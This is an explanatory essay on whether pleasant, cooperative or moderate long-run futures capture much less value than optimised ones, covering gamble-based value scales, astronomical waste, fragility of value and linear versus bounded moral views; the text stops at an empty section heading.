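# Whether cooperative or moderate long-run futures lose value compared with optimised ones

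## The question and how the value of a whole future is measured

If humanity survives the coming centuries, it could last for billions of years and settle a large part of the universe. Moral philosophers writing about this prospect have often asked how to prevent extinction. A newer debate is about whether a future in which everyone is free, healthy and glad to be alive could still hold only a small fraction of the value humanity could have reached. Some philosophers expect this of most futures that people reach without deliberately aiming for the best. Others reply that the loss appears only on certain moral views, or that people with different values can recover much of it by bargaining.

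In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), William MacAskill illustrates the worry with Cockaigne, a land of medieval legend where everyone stayed young and had endless food and sex. He suggests that a medieval peasant would probably mistake a rich country today for Cockaigne, though the people who live there know it is far from perfect. Present-day pictures of utopia could fall short in the same way. The comparison is a reason to distrust the feeling that a pleasant world must be close to the best one, but it is not evidence that the remaining gap is large. Philosophers need a scale of value to argue about the size of that gap.

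### Moderate, cooperative and optimised futures

Discussions of the question often conflate three kinds of future. A *moderate* future is good by ordinary standards, but nobody has shaped it to maximise any one account of value. In a *cooperative* future, groups with different values agree on how to use resources or on the rules they live under. In an *optimised* future, most resources go to the use that one account of value ranks highest. By definition, no future is both moderate and optimised, but a cooperative future can be either, because "cooperative" describes how people decided on the outcome rather than the outcome itself.

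In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, describe a cooperative deal that still leaves optimisers with nearly all the matter and energy. Environmentalists want above all to preserve natural ecosystems, while total utilitarians, who measure value by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, want to spread joy as widely as possible. The two groups could agree that the environmentalists control the Earth and the utilitarians expand to distant galaxies. Philosophers call such a deal a moral trade because it makes the world better by each party's own moral view.

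Other combinations are conceivable. A world government that forbade anyone to leave the solar system could impose a moderate future on people who wanted something else. A dictator could optimise the galaxies without anyone's consent, and a population that came to share one moral view could do so without bargaining. If a thousand groups divided the galaxies equally and each optimised its own share, the future would be cooperative but far from moderate. It would not count as optimised in the sense used here, because no single account of value would govern most of the resources.

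An objection to one kind of future therefore may not apply to another. The objection that a small society wastes the galaxies applies to moderation, but not to the deal between environmentalists and utilitarians. Optimisation does not guarantee value either, because optimisers who are mistaken about what is good may fill the galaxies with things that nobody else has reason to want.

### Common-sense utopia

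The debate's standard test case is what Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call common-sense utopia. In this scenario, a hundred billion people, about twelve times the present population, are alive at any time. They live on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose which of many groups and cultures to belong to. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

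This future is moderate and mostly cooperative. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that it would also achieve most of the value of the best future humanity could create. On this view, if people are rich and free to live as they wish, it matters little what they choose. Common-sense utopia is a useful case because it has no poverty, war or oppression, so anyone who thinks it would miss most of the attainable value has to give some other reason.

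### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go, which means there is only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a better one. They call a future *near-best*, or a *eutopia*, if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and *mostly great* if it has at least 50%.

Because the best feasible future is defined by a percentile, it depends on judgements about probabilities as well as about physics and ethics. If people had almost no chance of ever settling other stars, the best feasible future would be smaller, and common-sense utopia would score higher against it without changing.

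Percentages of value mean little until someone explains what it is for one future to be twice as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain it through gambles. Suppose that one prospect offers even odds of eutopia or early extinction, and another offers some lesser future with certainty. If the first prospect is better, eutopia is more than twice as good as the lesser future, and if it is not, eutopia is at most twice as good. The test extends to every fraction. Set the value of a best feasible future at 1 and that of extinction at 0. The value of a future X is then the probability *p* at which two prospects are equally good:

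- X for certain;
- a best feasible future with probability *p*, and extinction with probability 1 − *p*.

The second prospect has an expected value of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. If common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

Equal steps on this scale are equally valuable. Going from 10% to 20% of the best future's value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%, so crossing the threshold of a mostly-great future adds no extra value.

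The test also shows how demanding the claim of a large loss is. MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), describes a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble that has a 10% chance of producing one of the very best futures and otherwise ends in extinction after a few centuries. (The extinction is delayed so that the early deaths of people now alive don't decide the matter.) Their own intuitions strongly favour the sure thing, but anyone who thinks common-sense utopia is less than 10% as valuable as the best future has to say that the gamble is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse end up rejecting their intuition, so the case for a large loss has to be strong enough to justify doing that.

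MacAskill had put the difficulty more starkly a few months earlier in a written online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He described a similar utopia confined to the solar system and lasting about five billion years, until the Sun becomes a red giant. Humanity could affect roughly 10²² stars, so if value is proportional to the number of stars that people put to good use, this utopia has less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. A gamble with a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all those stars, and extinction otherwise, would then be better. MacAskill said that this "seems wild" and considered it the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He saw a problem even without tiny probabilities, when a guaranteed utopia is given up for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of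 extinction, although the gamble doubles the expected size. Yet he thought that views on which extra value counts for less and less also have grave problems, and he had no positive view that he was happy with.

Lukas Gloor, another participant, defended the moderate future on different grounds. He argued that it gives people alive today continuity for themselves and those they love, and that many of them have aims that need few resources. Even if other considerations count too, they need not overwhelm what existing people want. His reply partly challenges the scale itself, which ranks futures impartially and gives no separate weight to the wishes of people alive today.

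### What the scale takes for granted

The number *p* exists only if a moral view ranks uncertain prospects in an orderly way. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result about the preferences of a rational individual, and apply it to an impartial ranking of what is better. It has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
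- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

A ranking that meets all four conditions yields a numerical scale, and choosing what counts as 0 and 1 fixes every other number on it. Many non-consequentialist views, on which the rightness of an act depends on more than its outcomes, can supply such a ranking, but others cannot. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a view may violate the conditions without being obviously unreasonable.

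A person's ranking of futures violates completeness if they think that neither a contemplative religious civilisation nor a galaxy of scientific discovery is better than the other, and that the two are not equally good. It violates continuity if they hold that no chance of eutopia, however high, could make up for any added risk of extinction. Michael St Jules, also in the symposium, ranks outcomes in a way that depends on which other options are available, so adding a third option could reverse the ranking of two futures. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is any impartial goodness for the numbers to measure.

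Independence matters most for the gamble test. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, discusses risk-weighted expected utility theory as one alternative to ordinary expected value, but does not ultimately endorse it. Such a theory lets a person give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. She could think eutopia far more than twice as good as common-sense utopia and still prefer the safe future to a 50–50 gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale cannot represent her position, because it assigns the safe future more than half the value of eutopia whenever she prefers it to the gamble. The scale therefore does not distinguish caution about risk from satisfaction with modest amounts of good.

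The test concerns which prospect is better, not which one a person may choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone can hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because people shouldn't take large risks on others' behalf.

The fractions also can't be compared directly across moral views, because each view's scale assigns 1 to the best feasible future according to that view. Replying to a comment on the summary, MacAskill warned that it would be "a big mistake" to assume that the difference between 0 and 1 matters equally on every view, since that equality comes from the notation. This matters for any comparison between *linear* views, on which twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value, and *bounded* views, on which value has a ceiling.

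A low fraction shows how much better a future could have been, but that future can still be good. On a scale where extinction is 0, a future worth 0.00001 is like a fortune of a million dollars compared with one of a hundred billion. The person with a million has only 0.00001 as much, but is not poor. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many of the futures that would lose to a 60–40 gamble would be truly wonderful in absolute terms. Common-sense utopia would have far more joy, freedom and discovery than there is today, and they would be just as real.

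### From astronomical waste to better futures

The idea that a good world might forgo enormous value is older than this scale. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars, each able to power some 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support roughly 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, and each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ of them. Counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, he still put the loss above ten trillion potential lives per second.

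Bostrom advised utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than hurry to settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can change the date of settlement by years or decades. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He has elsewhere expressed the same idea as a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later authors who use that term usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from delay.

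A rule of this kind sorts futures into acceptable and unacceptable, which can lead people to treat all the acceptable ones alike. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out that actions can change how good the future is if people survive, as well as whether they survive. People may overlook this because survival leads to a future of massive expected value and extinction to one of almost none, and so conclude that an action is worth roughly as much as it adds to the chance of survival. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already allowed for losses of value other than extinction. It covers events that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, and on a linear view a permanent common-sense utopia would do that.

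MacAskill (2025) turned the point into a calculation in *Better Futures*, an essay series Forethought published in August 2025. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, most obviously through extinction, and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a fraction of the best feasible. MacAskill sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which he describes as close to his views. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 72% (80% × 90%).

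The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk to survival. MacAskill also gives the ratio for more hopeful views of survival combined with gloomier views of what follows:

| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
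| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

In general the ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) divided by (1 − *S*)*F*, and it exceeds 1 exactly when *S* is greater than *F*. The argument therefore does not apply to someone who expects extinction but thinks survivors would do well. Greg Colbourn, another participant in the symposium, estimated a roughly 90% chance that misaligned superintelligent AI wipes out the biosphere this century. If *S* and *F* are both 10%, the two gains are equal, at 9% each.

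These figures compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how hard each is to reduce. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that the prospects of improving *F* are uncertain, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority.

Much then depends on *F*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that *F* need not be close to zero even if few possible futures are mostly great. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at the design. Similarly, some people may come to hold the best moral view and trade with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this chance is enough to raise the expected value of the future comfortably above 1%. MacAskill's best guess, given survival, is 5–10%, though this sets aside the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering, which he calls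 a big caveat. If the chance of survival is 80%, the ratio is 396 when *F* is 1%, 76 when it is 5%, and 36 when it is 10%.

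## Why a pleasant future might hold a small share of the attainable value

Philosophers who expect *F* to be low rely on three claims, and a person can accept any of them without the others. The first is that a pleasant society may use very little of the matter and energy that humanity could reach. The second is that it may get much less good out of each unit than the best use would. The third is that it may get one important thing wrong, perhaps without noticing, and lose most of its value as a result. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures.

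On a linear view, a society's share of the attainable value is *r* × *e*, where *r* is the fraction of the reachable resources it uses and *e* is its efficiency, the value it gets from each unit as a fraction of what the best use would give. A society that settles one reachable galaxy in a thousand, with an efficiency of one tenth, gets one ten-thousandth of the attainable value. Fragility is a reason to expect a low *e* even where everyone is content.

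### Scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect. If value adds up across places, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one part in 20 billion of the value of a best feasible future, provided nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, cite estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way. If other galaxies are similar, there are between 2 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²² reachable stars, which fits the figure of 10²² given earlier.

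A society's small size is an easy flaw to miss. Making the society bigger doesn't make the people already in it better off, so they have little reason of their own to want it, and the people who might have lived elsewhere can't object because they never exist.

If value adds up across places, which many moral views deny, a future that settles only a small part of the reachable universe would hold a small share of the attainable value. But this is an objection to small futures, whether or not they are pleasant. A free and easygoing society that spread to every reachable galaxy would lose no value for this reason.

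Such a society might not be able to spread so far. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations start to expand at the same time, one to fill star systems with happy lives and the other only to expand as fast as possible. If the second always wins the race, it takes almost all the galaxies and does nothing good with them.

The first civilisation can respond by copying its rival's strategy, expanding at nearly full speed until the last reachable galaxies have owners and only then turning its resources to happy lives. Both sides would send out probes that build copies of themselves on arrival, and these already have to carry vast stores of technical data. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to that data. Because fuel and machinery make up most of a probe's mass, the added data might slow the journey by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the probe would fall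 a hundredth of a light year behind.

The universe is expanding, and only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so the race ends long before even that handicap becomes decisive, as it eventually would in an endless race. Error-correcting codes could also keep the instruction intact over many generations of copying. Spreading happiness would therefore need few resources beyond those needed to spread at all. Even if the two civilisations split the galaxies equally, without using up resources in the race, the result could be half as good as having the happy civilisation everywhere.

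The numbers in this argument are guesses, and the strategy takes patience. Owners of a star system may have to spend much of its energy defending it, and rich human lives take more resources than simple pleasure. But the argument removes one reason to think a civilisation must choose between size and quality. If large civilisations turn out to contain little happiness, the more likely cause is that nobody in charge wanted it enough.

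### Efficiency

A pleasant civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy, so that *r* is 1, could still miss most of the attainable value if the best uses of matter and energy are far better per unit than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they probably are. On a linear view, each large region adds to the total independently of the rest, so the highest total comes from repeating the most valuable arrangement as often as resources allow. They say this arrangement might be a planet whose history lasts an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

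If the best use is just over twice as good as an ordinary pleasant future, that is enough to stop the pleasant future from being mostly great. For the pleasant future to hold less than 1% of the attainable value, the best use has to be more than a hundred times as good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's first reason is that many things have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth, the size of cities, citations of scientific papers and the popularity of creative works all follow this pattern. But cities and fortunes grow partly because they are already large, and scientists cite papers partly because others have. No such process connects the value of one experience with that of another. Health programmes, which also vary enormously in the good they do per dollar, are a closer comparison, but much of that variation comes from how cheaply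 doctors can prevent or treat a disease, which is little evidence of how good a life can become.

A better reason to expect room for improvement is that evolution shaped humans to reproduce. Baum and Owe point out that it did not select for moral value, so by many moral standards people are probably not the best possible arrangement of matter. They call it "radical optimisation" to rearrange something completely so that it scores as high as possible by some criterion, for example by turning a planet into a giant mind. Their reasoning makes it likely that something better than human life is possible, but it doesn't show how much better.

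Moorhouse and MacAskill use reports of extreme experience to gauge the size of the gap. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the harmony he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, with "a few" as five, that makes each of those seconds worth about 60 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating. They add that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that larger and more complex minds might have experiences far beyond either man's. This is possible, but nobody has evidence about such minds.

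In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) surveyed 97 adults, asking them to compare the most intense pleasure they could remember with the second most intense, and to do the same for pain. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. Their hypothesis is that the strongest pleasures and pains open to people are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and happen often enough to matter for policy. The rival hypothesis is that the ratio is at most ten, or that experiences beyond that range are too rare to matter. If each step down from the peak halves the intensity, seven steps span a range of more than a hundred to one.

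A twofold gap between the highest and second-highest experiences suggests a fat tail. If ten experiences fall at random and evenly along a scale, the highest is on average only about 1.1 times the second highest, however long the scale is. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also suspect that people use ordinary 0–10 scales fairly evenly up to about 8 and fit a wide range of experience into the points above that. That would explain why routine happiness surveys miss the extremes.

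The evidence is still thin. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their support tentative, and they discuss six familiar facts that seem to count against the hypothesis and three that seem to support it. Their respondents relied on memory, and two people who say "twice as intense" may not mean the same thing. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, an earlier pilot study in which people rated their three best and three worst experiences, is not an independent check, because it comes from the Qualia Research Institute, to which Gómez-Emilsson belongs. Even a firm result about human feeling would not show how much pleasure a unit of energy could produce in some other kind of mind.

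Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty alone is enough, because a person who doubts whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat tail on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of a galaxy is twice as good as an ordinary pleasant use, and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good. On average, the best use is about 102 times as good. This is the relevant figure for someone who measures the stakes using the value of the ordinary use as a fixed unit. But the ordinary use has, on average, about 45% of the value of the best (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.001). This kind of uncertainty can therefore make the stakes very high without making it likely that a pleasant future has only a small share of the attainable value.

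One estimate from an online discussion among utilitarians is far larger than any of these ratios. It gives a civilisation that uses every joule to produce positive experience at least 10¹⁵ times the utility of one with ten billion happy people around every star. Bostrom's figures for simulated lives lead to the same ratio, because they imply 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10¹⁵ times ten billion. In this second calculation, each simulated mind counts for as much as one happy person, so the whole factor comes from the number of minds. It therefore depends on whether simulated minds can be conscious and whether twice as many happy minds are twice as good.

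Others in the discussion thought the comparison underestimated the moderate case. Forecasters expect the Earth alone to support more than ten billion people, and a civilisation that could reach the stars could also terraform planets, surround stars with solar collectors and run simulated people of its own. If such a civilisation supported a million times as many people per star, the ratio would fall to 10⁹.

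Critics also doubted that the optimised case was so good. A universe of minds that do nothing but feel pleasure may have no love, friendship or worthwhile challenges, and many people would find it undesirable however many minds it had. Some improvements would take few resources. The civilisation could let simulated people switch themselves off, which would matter to people who care about consent, and few happy people would use the option. One participant guessed that giving the minds company and surroundings would reduce their number by no more than a factor of ten. If so, a future with love and friendship could still have an advantage of at least 10¹⁴, compared with the original 10¹⁵, and the estimate would support creating many minds rather than limiting them to pleasure.

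Even if the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, it doesn't follow that futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, considers this argument and finds it inadequate, partly because a civilisation can put any fraction of its galaxies to the best use. On a linear view, if it does so with a tenth of them, it achieves at least a tenth of the attainable value, as long as the rest are no worse than empty.

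### Fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is an early and forceful statement of the third premise. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, claimed that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of monotony, and so replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that more than one such omission, though not every one, would remove almost all of a future's value.

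He was arguing against the hope that machines without human values would still build something wonderful. He had no objection to strange beings with pleasures that people today can't imagine. The people of common-sense utopia have human values, so his argument gives no direct reason to think their society is nearly worthless. His first example, the mind that never gets bored, is a problem for some optimised futures, because a civilisation that fills the galaxies with copies of a single moment of bliss is doing much the same thing.

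Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to societies that human beings run and approve of. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment or rigid social rank, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame the older wrongs on moral beliefs rather than poverty, so they don't expect wealth alone to prevent new ones. The historical record is good evidence that grave errors are common and hard for a society's own members to see, but it is weaker evidence about a society that is free and peaceful as well as rich, because fewer people there could silence critics.

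A future society could go wrong in how it treats digital beings, which might vastly outnumber biological people. If humans own these beings as they now own software, the beings may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, and if shutting one down is a death, enormous numbers of them would die. If they were given full rights instead, their population could grow until they held most of the votes. Anyone who thinks that human values have special importance might then regard nearly everything worthwhile as lost.

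A society could also act on a mistaken account of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that only the quality of conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists say that a life goes well when people get what they want. Today these accounts mostly support the same policies, because money, health and education improve lives on all three. A civilisation that can design minds could create lives that are good on one account and bad on another. It might fill the galaxies with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and love nobody, which an objective-list theorist would count as an almost total loss. If it chose lives of striving and friendship instead, a hedonist might consider that a tremendous waste of resources.

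Population size raises the same difficulty. The total view counts all wellbeing, but on a critical-level view only wellbeing above some positive level adds value, and any shortfall below it subtracts value. A thousand people with a wellbeing of 2 each have a total of 2,000, while ten people with 100 each have a total of 1,000, so the larger population is better on the total view. With a critical level of 3, the larger population is worth −1,000 and the smaller one 970. A future full of happy digital beings that exist only long enough to perform one task might therefore be very good on the total view but have negative value on a critical-level view.

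Mistakes about how much future years matter can lose just as much value. Suppose a society values each year 2% less than the year before. It would give up half a unit of value in every year from the 200th onwards to gain one unit next year. If the future lasts a million years and every year actually matters equally, that trade loses about half a million units.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option, meaning one that is great on most reasonable moral views. They also offer a psychological reason why people overlook this. Someone may believe that getting a certain thing would make their life nearly ideal, then get it and find more to want. People approaching utopia might likewise revise their ideas of it. The comparison is imperfect because the inhabitants of a flawed future might not feel that anything is missing. They could even engineer their own and their children's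 preferences to be satisfied with what they have.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill model fragility by scoring a future between 0 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplying the scores. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

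Now take five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has a mean of 1/2, so the mean of their product is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The chance that the product exceeds some value *v* is

1 − *v*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *v*.

The 75th percentile is about 0.034 and the 99.9th is about 0.48. If the 99.9th percentile represents the best feasible future, as it does in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a future that is better than three-quarters of futures has only 7% of the best one's value. Their formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64, which reduces the share to 5%. On that definition, about 0.6% of futures are mostly great. A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors just qualifies, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

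Some familiar goods seem to work this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people become extremely rich when many factors, including luck, all go well at once. They also describe someone with good friends, money and work who suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. Without that one problem their life would be excellent, but with it their wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life. The example makes it plausible that some misfortunes reduce wellbeing multiplicatively. Other gaps are easier to make up for, and a person with few hobbies but many friends may have lost very little.

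The results depend heavily on how the scores relate to one another. The table takes the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future and varies the rule:

| Rule for the five scores | Share of the best at the 75th percentile | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, multiplied | 5% | 0.6% |
| Identical scores, multiplied | 24% | 13% |
| Independent scores, averaged | 64% | 62% |

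A society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably think carefully about wellbeing too, so a future that scores well on one dimension is likely to score well on others. Even if the scores were identical across dimensions, most futures would still fall short. Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them makes a much bigger difference, because a high score on one dimension can then make up for a low score on another. A rule somewhere between multiplying and averaging best fits the view that a happy but uniform society has lost something, though far from everything.

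The number of factors is also arbitrary. Each extra factor halves the mean, and splitting wellbeing into joy and freedom from pain is enough to add one. With a hundred factors, the mean is about 10⁻³⁰. The result depends just as much on the range of scores. If people can reliably keep every score between 0.8 and 1, the mean with five factors is 0.59, and more than nine in ten futures are mostly great. The model therefore shows how a few hidden flaws could ruin a future, but it is not independent evidence that they will.

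Scores between 0 and 1 also exclude any future worse than extinction. A civilisation could have negative value if it spread suffering wildlife to other planets, or created digital minds and mistreated them. Allowing negative scores doesn't solve the problem, because the product of two negative scores is positive, so a future with two moral disasters would count as good. If *e* can be negative, greater scale can make a future worse as well as better, and a common-sense utopia around one star would be better than a civilisation with negative value that spanned 20 billion galaxies.

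## Which moral views imply a large loss

How much value a moderate future loses depends on the moral view used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many are. A view is fussy if a mostly-great future is very unlikely (less than 1%, say), given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

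"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that most plausible moral views are fussy. It sorts views by how much more value a civilisation can achieve with more resources, then looks for a kind that is both easygoing and plausible.

### Linear views

On a linear view, a new planet of happy people makes the world better by the same amount whether it is the second or the billionth. Total utilitarianism is the best-known example.

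Suppose the best feasible future puts every reachable star to the best use. A future is then mostly great only if *r* × *e* is at least 0.5. A civilisation therefore has to settle at least half of the reachable stars, and if it settles all of them, it has to use them at least half as well as possible.

Value could also grow faster than resources. Views on which it does are even fussier than linear ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views very implausible, partly because they imply that it is worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

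In practice, extra galaxies might matter less to a classical utilitarian than this suggests. She might put other aims ahead of filling the galaxies with happy lives, such as trying to produce infinite value, trade with distant civilisations that she can reason about but never contact, or bargain with whoever may be running our universe as a simulation. She would try the most promising approaches to each aim first, so later resources would add less. This does little to raise the value of a common-sense utopia on her view, because its inhabitants aren't pursuing these aims.

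### Fanaticism

The main objection to linear views is that they are *fanatical*, meaning they rank a tiny chance of an enormous good above the certainty of a very large one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ of a near-best future. The utopia is worth about 10⁻²², because it uses one of about 10²² reachable stars, so the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable. Few people can believe that a gamble with a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia.

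Moorhouse and MacAskill find the ranking troubling in itself, even if a person who accepts it thinks it wrong to take such gambles.

Someone who holds a linear view could respond by changing the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that maximising expected value is less plausible in cases like Pascal's Mugging, where a stranger promises an astronomical reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Tarsney's alternative relies on stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. He argues that, given enough background uncertainty about how good the options are, this rule gives most of the plausible recommendations of expected value and avoids most of its problems.

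Taken alone, neither option in the 0.001% case dominates the other, because the utopia is more likely to reach a modest level of value and the gamble is more likely to reach the highest level. A person who follows the dominance rule may therefore be free to choose the utopia while still believing that twice as many happy planets are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill's fractions would then not apply to her view, because they depend on every gamble being better than, worse than or equal to every other.

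The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give an argument that fanaticism is hard to escape. Someone starts with a good outcome for certain and trades it for a 99% chance of something a thousand times as good. Each further trade multiplies the prize by a thousand and the probability by 0.99. After 1,146 trades the probability is about 0.001%. If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original certainty. On a bounded view, some of the trades are not improvements, because making the prize a thousand times larger adds almost nothing once value is close to its limit.

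The reachable universe is too small for this chain, since seven increases of a thousandfold each would take one star to a tenth of the 10²² stars. With tenfold increases, it takes 22 trades to get from one star for certain to a 0.001% probability of 10²² stars, and each trade has to cut the probability by about 41%. Many people would refuse the first trade, and that wouldn't seem unreasonable. The argument is a serious one about value in general, but it is a weak objection to preferring common-sense utopia to the gambles humanity could actually face.

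### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Avoiding fanaticism is one reason to think that value is bounded. The most natural bounded view applies the limit to the total value of the universe. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of everything that exists, so there are very probably a vast number of alien civilisations elsewhere, and humanity can make only a very small difference to the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a curve which flattens towards a limit is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is nearly linear over the range that humanity can affect, and just as fussy as a linear view.

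Suppose value follows the curve *v*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as the amount of good *x* grows. A moderate future adds 2 units of good, and the best feasible future adds 100. In an otherwise empty universe, they are worth 0.67 and 0.99, so the moderate future has 67% of the attainable value. If the rest of the universe already contains a million units, the moderate future adds only about 2% of the value humanity could add, as it would on a linear view.

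Some curves behave differently. With *v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/2), adding *x* units to a universe that already has *W* units raises its value by

e^(−*W*/2) × (1 − e^(−*x*/2)).

The background *W* shrinks every gain by the same factor, so the ratios between gains don't change. The moderate future therefore has 63% of the value humanity could add, however much good exists elsewhere. For this curve, Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument works only if the limit is so high that even humanity's best efforts would reach a small fraction of it.

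A person could adopt the exponential curve with a low limit to remain easygoing, but she would have to be extremely averse to bad futures. If humanity removed 20 units of value from a rich universe, the loss would be about 22,000 times the gain from the best feasible future. She would therefore have to prefer extinction to a gamble with a 1 in 20,000 chance of that bad future and the best feasible future otherwise.

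Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a related result for many theories on which the value of a world isn't simply the sum of the values of its parts. If enough people exist whom our choices don't affect, a wide range of these theories agree in practice with some theory that does add up the parts. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their mean wellbeing, is an example. If *N* people exist elsewhere with a mean wellbeing of *A*, and humanity adds *n* people with a mean of *a*, the overall mean changes by

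*n*(*a* − *A*)/(*N* + *n*).

When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is almost proportional to *n*(*a* − *A*), which is the value of the new people on a critical-level view with critical level *A*. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for such results to matter.

This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that size matters on many views that seem not to depend on it. But greater size can make things worse on some of these views. On average utilitarianism, adding a galaxy of happy people makes things worse if people elsewhere are happier.

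### A limit on the difference humanity makes

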